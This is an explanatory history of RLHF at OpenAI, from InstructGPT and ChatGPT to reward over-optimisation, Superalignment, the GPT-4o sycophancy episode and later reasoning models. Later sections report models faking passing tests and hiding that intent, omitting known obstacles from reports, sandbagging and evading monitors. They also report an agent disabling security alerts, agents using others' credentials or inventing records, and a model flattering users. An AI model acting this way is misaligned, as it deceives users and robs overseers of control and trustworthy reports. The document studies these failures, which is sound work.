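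Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, which usually followed instructions even if doing so could lead to harm. They had chosen to train the models this way, telling labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Training a model to refuse would have required deciding which requests to refuse in which product, and they left those decisions for later work.

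### The alignment tax

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some things it had done well. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax". It worried them because, as Christiano had argued before 2017, developers have an incentive to use an unaligned system if aligning it makes it perform worse.

Their remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During RL, the program also trained it to predict passages from the data GPT-3 had first learned from. If z is such a passage, π the policy and π₀ the supervised model, training maximises the average of:

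$$r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \gamma \ln \pi(z)$$

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty, for a request x and an answer y. The third term grows as the model gets better at predicting ordinary text, and γ sets how much that counts. The researchers used a β of 0.02 and a γ of 27.8.

The table shows the effect on the largest models when each prompt includes a few examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. All scores are out of 100.

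| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RL | RL with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in the original text recovered most of the loss without making labellers like the answers noticeably less. It worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained with the original text mixed in scored 15.2, and the model trained without it scored 13.1. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not work, even at 100 times its usual value. That penalty keeps the model's answers to customers' requests close to what they were before RL, but it does not train the model on anything else.

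Fine-tuning also required computing power, though far less than the original training. Training the largest GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, or about 0.1 and 1.6 per cent as much. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks at least, spending more on aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. These figures leave out the labellers' wages and the experimental runs, but the researchers wrote that the total was still a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

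### Whose preferences the model learned

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Earlier projects had mostly needed people who could judge a summary, but customers' requests could be about anything, including politics, sex and violence. Applicants therefore took a screening test. The researchers compared the applicants' judgements of which texts were sensitive and which answers were better with their own, looking for roughly 75 per cent agreement. They also graded the applicants' replies to delicate requests and asked for which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

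Most of those hired were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of these labellers, and did not claim that it had learned human values. The labellers were paid and followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers, so the researchers' preferences shaped the data too. So did those of the customers who wrote the requests, although the labellers saw only the request and had to guess what its writer wanted. The customers were not typical of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which favoured people in the employees' networks. A customer's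 interests can also differ from its users', for example if it wants a model that keeps them on its website for as long as possible.

Two experiments tested whether the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 people. New labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. These models correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by the labellers they were trained on and 70 per cent of those made by the others. But the new labellers came from the same two companies, so the experiments can't show what other groups of people would have preferred.

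Labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, and to save money the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons. When people disagree about a request, the reward model learns something close to an average. Ouyang and colleagues thought averaging was sometimes wrong, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority whose members should have more say. They suggested models that could adapt to the values of different groups, and added that no single system could satisfy everyone.

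### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web at the end of November 2022. The company published no paper on the model, so the main account of its training is a few paragraphs in the launch post (OpenAI, 2022). There, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with small differences in data collection.

ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's mainly in that the data consisted of conversations. In the first stage, trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of a dialogue, and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it rewrote as dialogue. For the second stage, trainers talked with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives, which the trainers ranked. It repeated the reward modelling and RL several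 times. OpenAI also tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, which it had not done when training InstructGPT. The starting model was also new and came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

ChatGPT drew on people from several RLHF projects, including one at DeepMind. Schulman is listed first in the post's acknowledgements, while Lowe and Leike are far down the list. Schulman told TalkRL that he "wasn't a core contributor" to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the software and details of RL training. His own project had been WebGPT (2021), in which a version of GPT-3 searched the web and answered questions with citations, much as DeepMind's GopherCite did a few months later. Christina Kim and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT with him, are listed third and fourth. Jacob Menick, first author on the GopherCite paper, is fifth.

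In the same interview, held not long after DeepMind published Sparrow, Schulman explained why he had turned to human feedback. GPT-3 had impressed him, and he thought the next step was to make such models useful. He worried less about random disagreement between raters than about biases they shared, because a large amount of noisy data can be as good as a smaller, cleaner set. As an example of a shared bias, he said that people often prefer longer answers, so a careless project ends up with a wordy model.

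OpenAI wrote in ChatGPT's launch post that the model was often too wordy, and blamed trainers who preferred answers that looked more comprehensive, along with over-optimisation of the reward model. The post also gave three reasons why ChatGPT sometimes stated falsehoods convincingly. RL had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. Training it to imitate written answers also caused problems, because the right answer depends on what the model knows, and the trainer who wrote the answer may know different things. A model that learns to reproduce facts it doesn't know may learn to make things up.

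Releasing ChatGPT seemed risky inside OpenAI. *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), on the website techyes, reports that the team discussed turning the model into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and that Schulman argued for keeping it general. Chatbots had a poor record, and Facebook's Galactica had just gone offline after generating false research. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, already in development. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by January 2023, according to estimates cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

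### How much was due to RLHF

ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT in its starting model, training data, interface and price, and OpenAI published no experiment that varied these one at a time. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures.

Neither a stronger base model nor training on human feedback can by itself explain ChatGPT's sudden popularity, because both had already been available without attracting a mass audience. Leike said after the release that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Models that followed instructions had been there even longer. The new elements in November 2022 were a free page where anyone could hold a conversation and a model trained for conversation. Leike mentioned the chat interface, but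 also thought the model was better aligned with what people wanted. Schulman said it inferred people's intentions more readily, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

The interface could hardly have succeeded without some training of this kind, because the original GPT-3 would often have answered a question with more questions. But supervised fine-tuning on written examples might have been enough to fix that. The InstructGPT paper has the best evidence on what the later stages added. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size about 73 per cent of the time.

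RL may not account for all of this large gain. The supervised model was trained only on the written examples, while InstructGPT was also trained using rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, so it drew on much more human work. Labellers had also written 89 per cent of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning, whereas all the prompts used in RL and in the test came from customers. InstructGPT had therefore been trained on requests much more like those in the test. A fairer experiment would have trained the supervised model on an equal amount of new human writing in response to customers' requests. The supervised model did best on toxicity, although labellers liked its answers least and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken.

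OpenAI thought of RLHF as bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. In the InstructGPT announcement, it argued that RLHF could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2 per cent as much compute and data as pretraining.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, directly supported this view. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The average score was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after. But GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA after RLHF. Before RLHF, answers to which it assigned a probability of 80 per cent were right about 80 per cent of the time, but afterwards its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

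## Human feedback in OpenAI's alignment plans since 2022

In August 2022, seven months after making InstructGPT the default on its API, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, a plan for aligning artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu signed the plan, which has three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. RLHF, which had begun at OpenAI as a project of two or three people, now came first in the company's public strategy. Leike, Schulman and Wu also explained why they did not expect RLHF to be enough.

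### The plan of August 2022

RLHF was OpenAI's main technique for aligning the language models it had released. Training InstructGPT had required about 20,000 hours of human feedback. OpenAI took the model's success as a sign that developers could gain a lot from alignment work with few resources, but conceded that the model was far from fully aligned. Some customers also found its writing much less creative than GPT-3's, which OpenAI had not noticed when testing it on public benchmarks. This was one reason the company valued its API for alignment research, since paying customers used it for a very wide range of tasks.

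Most of those tasks were easy for people to supervise. RLHF relies on people to evaluate a system's work accurately, and OpenAI expected that they would no longer be able to do this as models improved. Few people could find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper. A model trained on the judgements of people who miss such flaws might learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI therefore did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI, but thought it worth perfecting because debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all build on it.

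For the second part of the plan, OpenAI mainly followed recursive reward modelling, which Leike had proposed at DeepMind. It counted the book summaries and WebGPT as early examples, along with a model that wrote critical comments on its own summaries. People who read these comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The comments also helped when a person had deliberately written a plausible but wrong summary. But finding more flaws is useful only if they are real and important, and OpenAI warned that an assistant's subtle biases could spread through the evaluations it helped with.

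The third and most ambitious part was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Human researchers would increasingly review the system's work, and the system would help align its successors. OpenAI wanted to do this because it knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find.

This assumes that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. But a proposal for aligning a future system may look sound until someone builds the system. OpenAI gave other reasons for optimism. The research system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. Language models already contained a lot of information about human values from their training text, did not pursue goals of their own "out of the box", and could do the work without unrestricted internet access.

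OpenAI also acknowledged that even the least capable model able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous if it was badly aligned. It wrote that the plan gave too little weight to robustness and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and that the company had invested too little in both.

### Gao and colleagues on over-optimisation

Even when people judge well, a policy can be trained for too long on a reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with summaries. Measuring this properly with people would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a program in place of human labellers.

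"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) used InstructGPT's reward model as a "gold" model whose scores were treated as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They could then optimize a policy against a small model's score and check at any point how the gold model scored the result.

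They tried two ways of pursuing the score. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which GopherCite and Sparrow also used: the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, and found that its square root, d, gave the simplest curves. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

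$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers, for example, moves the policy about 1.8 nats. If the original policy's average gold score is zero, the gold score R after a distance d is approximately:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes how much the policy gains as it begins to move, and β how quickly the gain wears off. Their values differ between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone about 2.7 times as far out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, RL would raise the gold score to a peak of about 1.8 at a divergence of 20 nats. By 148 nats, the answers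 would be no better than before training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested its predictions with up to 60,000, and the formula still held. The RL formula is less satisfactory near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models gave predictably better results, because β fell smoothly as their size grew. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same ones four times did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still identifies the lack of an explicit law for the number of comparisons as a gap in this work.

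The KL penalty is a standard part of RLHF, but at a given distance it raised only the small reward model's score, with no measurable improvement in the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their settings, since they had tried only a limited range. The penalty can still be useful, because stopping early is often the right thing to do, but developers still have to work out when to stop.

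Why do the curves turn down at all? Random error in the reward model can't explain it. Suppose its score s is the true quality plus an independent error, both with an average of zero and a bell-shaped distribution. The expected true quality of an answer with score s is then:

$$\text{expected quality} = s \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

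If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1, but a higher score still means a better answer. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be more systematic. Gao and colleagues thought the main cause was that the policy moves on to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

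The formula also gives a reason to collect feedback in rounds, as OpenAI had done for summaries and ChatGPT. Retraining the reward model between rounds returns the policy to near the steep early part of the curve. With the same invented values, a policy that moves a distance of 8 in one round gains about 1.3, while four rounds of 2 gain about 5.8 in total. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The researchers had not tested either assumption, and they expected that adding rounds would eventually stop helping.

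Some developers have since dropped the separate reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls in much the same way with these methods. The RL formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model, and any training that relies on a limited set of judgements seems to be exposed to it.

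The gold model only imitated InstructGPT's labellers and could not be fooled in the way people are. The experiment therefore measured the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues gave the simulated hand from 2017 as an example of the second gap. They also warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which their policies were not.

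### Superalignment

OpenAI described the limits of RLHF more bluntly in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The company thought such AI could arrive within the decade. OpenAI wrote that its existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" because people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist.

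The team had four years to solve the main technical problems, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The goal was still an automated alignment researcher, now with roughly human-level ability. The team would train it with AI-assisted evaluation, search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network, and finally test its methods by checking whether they caught models deliberately trained to be misaligned. This gave robustness and interpretability the emphasis that OpenAI had admitted they lacked in its 2022 plan. In a footnote, OpenAI said that its assumption that models cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training might also fail.

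The announcement also raised the new question of how a system will behave on the harder part of its work if people can judge only the easier part. The team studied this by analogy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). A person supervising a superhuman system is a weak supervisor with a strong student, and researchers can imitate that by having a small model supervise a large one.

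In the experiment, a model of about GPT-2's ability first learned a task from correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4 on correct labels, which showed what it could do with a perfect supervisor. They measured the share of the gap between the two that the student recovered:

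$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scored 60 per cent, the correctly trained model 90 and the student 75, the student would recover half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's errors would recover none of it.

The students consistently did better than their supervisors. Apparently GPT-4 could already do many of the tasks well, and the faulty labels were enough to indicate which task was intended. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues improved the results by also rewarding the student for keeping its confident answers when they contradicted the labels. With this method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

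The results were much weaker on predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also pointed out that their analogy could make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing that touched on these tasks, whereas a superhuman system may need abilities that no one has written down. Human errors might also be easier for such a system to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4, because the system's training text is full of them.

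OpenAI took the other approach with CriticGPT and improved the supervisor. It trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Leike was the senior author, and two other authors, Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, had earlier worked on Sparrow and GopherCite at DeepMind.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF but changed the task to make the human judgements more reliable. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had just discovered it. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique should mention and avoided much of the difficulty of judging code.

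CriticGPT caught more of the bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in most cases. But it also reported problems that did not exist, which can mislead a reviewer. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did alone. That result matters most for the 2022 plan, which depended on AI help improving people's judgements overall. The test covered short pieces of code where the fault was usually in one place. OpenAI said it was starting to bring similar models into its RLHF labelling.

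By the time the CriticGPT paper appeared in June 2024, the Superalignment team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned in mid-May, and OpenAI had moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised. Schulman took over the alignment work, then left in August for Anthropic, a competitor that Leike had already joined. They were two of the three people who had signed the 2022 plan. The team had lasted ten months of its intended four years, too short a time to test whether its plan could succeed.

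### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In 2022, OpenAI worried that models might tell evaluators what they wanted to hear about tasks too difficult to check. In April 2025, ChatGPT behaved similarly in ordinary conversation, telling users what they wanted to hear.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised them excessively and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

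According to the account, RLHF at OpenAI had by then become RL with several reward signals at once, run after supervised fine-tuning. Some signals were for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and others were for whether users liked the answer. OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give each signal.

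The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. OpenAI judged that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In the cases that Gao and colleagues measured, reward models predicted the labeller's judgments wrongly, whereas here the buttons may have recorded quite accurately what users liked at the time. A more accurate model of users' clicks would not have prevented the problem. OpenAI's trained labellers worked under written instructions and had a reason to check an answer. Users had no such instructions, and a user who has just been praised may be the person least able to notice the problem.

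OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the flattery either. Automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the new reward signal also encouraged. OpenAI said it would in future treat such behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

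### Written policies as a source of reward

OpenAI had already begun to rely less on raters for some decisions. People comparing answers to a dangerous request may disagree about which answers are acceptable, and their choices convey a policy only indirectly. When training GPT-4, OpenAI therefore used the model itself to classify answers according to written rules, for example by whether a refusal was in the desired style, and added the result to the reward from human feedback. DeepMind had also combined rules and preferences in Sparrow, but had relied on people to judge whether the model broke each rule.

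*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) went further by teaching a model the text of the policies. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series, models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The training starts with a model that is already good at reasoning but has had no safety training, and proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. It can quote the policy as it reasons.
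2. Another model, which also has the policy, grades these answers, and the program keeps the good ones.
3. The program removes the policy from the prompts, and the original model learns from the remaining examples through supervised fine-tuning. It thus learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. The model then trains with RL on further requests. The grading model supplies the reward, again using the policy, but sees only the answer and not the reasoning.

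In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in a simple code how to pay for an adult website without the police being able to trace the payment. The model decodes the message, recalls that it should not help anyone conceal a crime, and declines. Guan and colleagues reported that o1, trained in this way, refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than OpenAI's earlier models.

The method needs no human-written examples or human comparisons for safety. People still write the policies, which are easier to inspect and change than a reward model's parameters. But a policy can be incomplete, as Sparrow's rules were, and a grading model can misapply it. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a new approach to preventing disallowed content. Safety is judged by the model's output, so the model can give a partial or general answer where it would earlier have refused.

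### Answers a program can check

Deliberative alignment relies on reasoning that models learned through a different kind of RL. When a maths problem has a known solution, or tests can show whether a piece of code works, a program can supply the reward without asking anyone's opinion. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and training strengthens those that lead to a correct result. OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1, the first of these models, in 2024. In general, though, checking answers this way is much cheaper than collecting human opinions, and it works for problems that most labellers couldn't solve.

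This also brought back the weakness that RLHF was meant to overcome. Software tests are a reward function written in advance, and a model can pass them without doing the work, as in CoastRunners. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned to end a program early so that the tests never ran but the system still recorded a success. The model often stated this intention in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, it still cheated in many cases but stopped writing about it.

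Preventing this kind of cheating has become a large part of OpenAI's alignment work. On 29 September 2026, the company published guidelines for RL training and described them as a step towards "safety cases", the structured arguments engineers use to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's first recommendation was to avoid rewarding models for exploiting their training tasks. It advised developers to clean up the tasks using AI agents and manual review, and to adjust the automatic graders to penalise attempted exploits. It also advised against letting the graders see the model's reasoning, presumably because of what Baker and colleagues had found.

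In this kind of training, people check the tasks and the graders that will score many answers, instead of comparing two answers from the model. A mistaken comparison adds a little noise to a reward model, but an overlooked flaw in a grader can reward the same trick every time a model uses it.

### Human judgement in the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it its most capable broadly deployed model to date. The *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes that range from what was in its pre-training data to how OpenAI grades it during RL. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in its account of training, says that RL teaches the model to reason and that reasoning helps it follow OpenAI's policies. Neither passage mentions people comparing answers.

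However, people still supply training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that follows the European Union's AI Act, lists material from OpenAI's vendors and from experienced professionals who produced examples of real office work. OpenAI may also train on users' conversations with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out. The summary also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that users, human trainers and researchers had provided or generated some of that model's training data.

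These categories are broad enough to include preference comparisons and thumbs-up ratings, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for either. It probably still uses some feedback of this kind, because no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful, and as recently as 2025 the company listed users' approval among its reward signals. OpenAI has not disclosed how much such feedback counts in training Astra. In 2022 it presented human preferences as its main technique for alignment, but it no longer does.

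OpenAI's evidence for alignment has also changed. InstructGPT's main result was how often labellers preferred its answers. For Astra, OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring of models at work, and AI agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Human ratings of answers are not among them. The AI agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones, which a rater who saw only the final answer could easily miss.

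This is a form of the AI-assisted evaluation that OpenAI planned in 2022, but that plan assumed that research models would not need to act independently or have unrestricted internet access. OpenAI now gives models that do research inside the company substantial access to tools, computing power and internal systems. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts as well and disabled them.

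Supervision has also become harder in the way OpenAI anticipated in the Superalignment footnote. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. In these tests, it was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Overall, though, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

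People can now also intervene in a way that the labellers could not during the 2019 sign error. OpenAI says that in Astra's internal use, the monitoring system pages people who can halt the work. The September guidelines recommend that the system also pause a training run automatically. Both measures depend on the monitors noticing the problem.

According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 models did about as well as Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but when reporting on their work they more often left out obstacles they knew about. Someone comparing two such reports might well prefer the one that mentions no problems.

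## The dispute over whether RLHF helped alignment

Some safety researchers think RLHF routinely hides a model's faults instead of removing them. For example, a rater who prefers reports that mention no problems rewards the model for leaving problems out. These researchers also argue that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by making AI profitable, and that calling it "alignment" confuses pleasing users with keeping powerful systems safe. Christiano replied to most of these criticisms in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in late January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. He defended the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and the argument continued in the comments.

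### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

GPT-3 was hard to use because it answered requests with more requests. Critics argue that RLHF removed this obstacle for the whole industry by teaching the model to follow instructions. They say money then went into larger models, which left less time to solve the safety problems that RLHF doesn't address.

Christiano answered that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue. He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought companies would then have developed it for their own reasons. He also doubted that safety researchers had sped up AI much by accident, since they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to.

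Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he called approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was an overstatement, since OpenAI had changed much else.

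Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka were counting different things. Habryka included what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent on AI internally, and guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He supposed that spending could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that half of this variation was due to the success of particular products. That half came to between $50 billion and $125 billion, and ChatGPT had to account for only 8 to 20 per cent of it to reach $10 billion. Christiano then said he would probably accept the figure, which was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent in spending as Habryka defined it.

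They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring AGI. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2 to 5 per cent for one year would bring AGI forward by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week for one year's increase, and one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly into AGI, making it perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

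Both men offered these numbers as rough estimates of ChatGPT's effect, and they disagreed about how much of it came from RLHF. Habryka put RLHF's share at half or more, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, which would make RLHF's share very small. In a footnote, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought a stronger criticism of safety researchers at OpenAI was that they had helped train language models at all.

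Christiano also questioned how much a delay would have helped. He argued that if developers hold back a method that makes models useful, people underestimate what the models can do. Spending stays low, then jumps when people find out, and the faster progress that follows cancels part of the delay. He expected most of the effective work on safety to come when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. One reader objected that more capable systems would be just as useful to reckless developers, and that it would be better to reach that point and then agree not to rush. Christiano's argument depends on people using the later period well, and shifting the timing by a few weeks would hardly change that.

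Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks. He expected governments to find AI much harder to regulate with both Microsoft and Google committed to it. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier instead, because large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals and sudden breakthroughs might frighten the public into supporting regulation.

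### Would others have done the same?

A commenter argued to Christiano that his and his colleagues' work on RLHF had been neutral if others would soon have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not. Christiano replied that the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to get something done sooner or in a different way. In his view, starting early gave researchers more time for the next steps and a cleaner method than the improvised fixes that companies might otherwise have chosen.

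Habryka pointed out that after GPT-3 appeared, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training. He discounted Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Its early work was substantial, however. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes how Anthropic trained helpful and harmless assistants in 2022 by letting raters converse with its models on any subject. In another project that year, Anthropic had an AI system identify answers that broke written rules, which reduced the need for human raters.

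Amodei and Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, helped to found Anthropic. Its work therefore shows that people who already knew RLHF could rebuild it elsewhere, but is little evidence of whether others would have thought of it. Habryka's comment left out DeepMind, which had trained GopherCite and Sparrow on human judgements before ChatGPT came out. But DeepMind was OpenAI's partner in the original collaboration, so it is no more independent than Anthropic. The academic groups that had fine-tuned models on instructions without RL are better evidence, at least that others could have developed a substitute, though OpenAI's labellers liked those models much less than InstructGPT.

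The two men also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and made something equally good even if no one had worked on RLHF before. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman said on TalkRL that the next step after GPT-3 was to make such models useful, which fits Christiano's view better.

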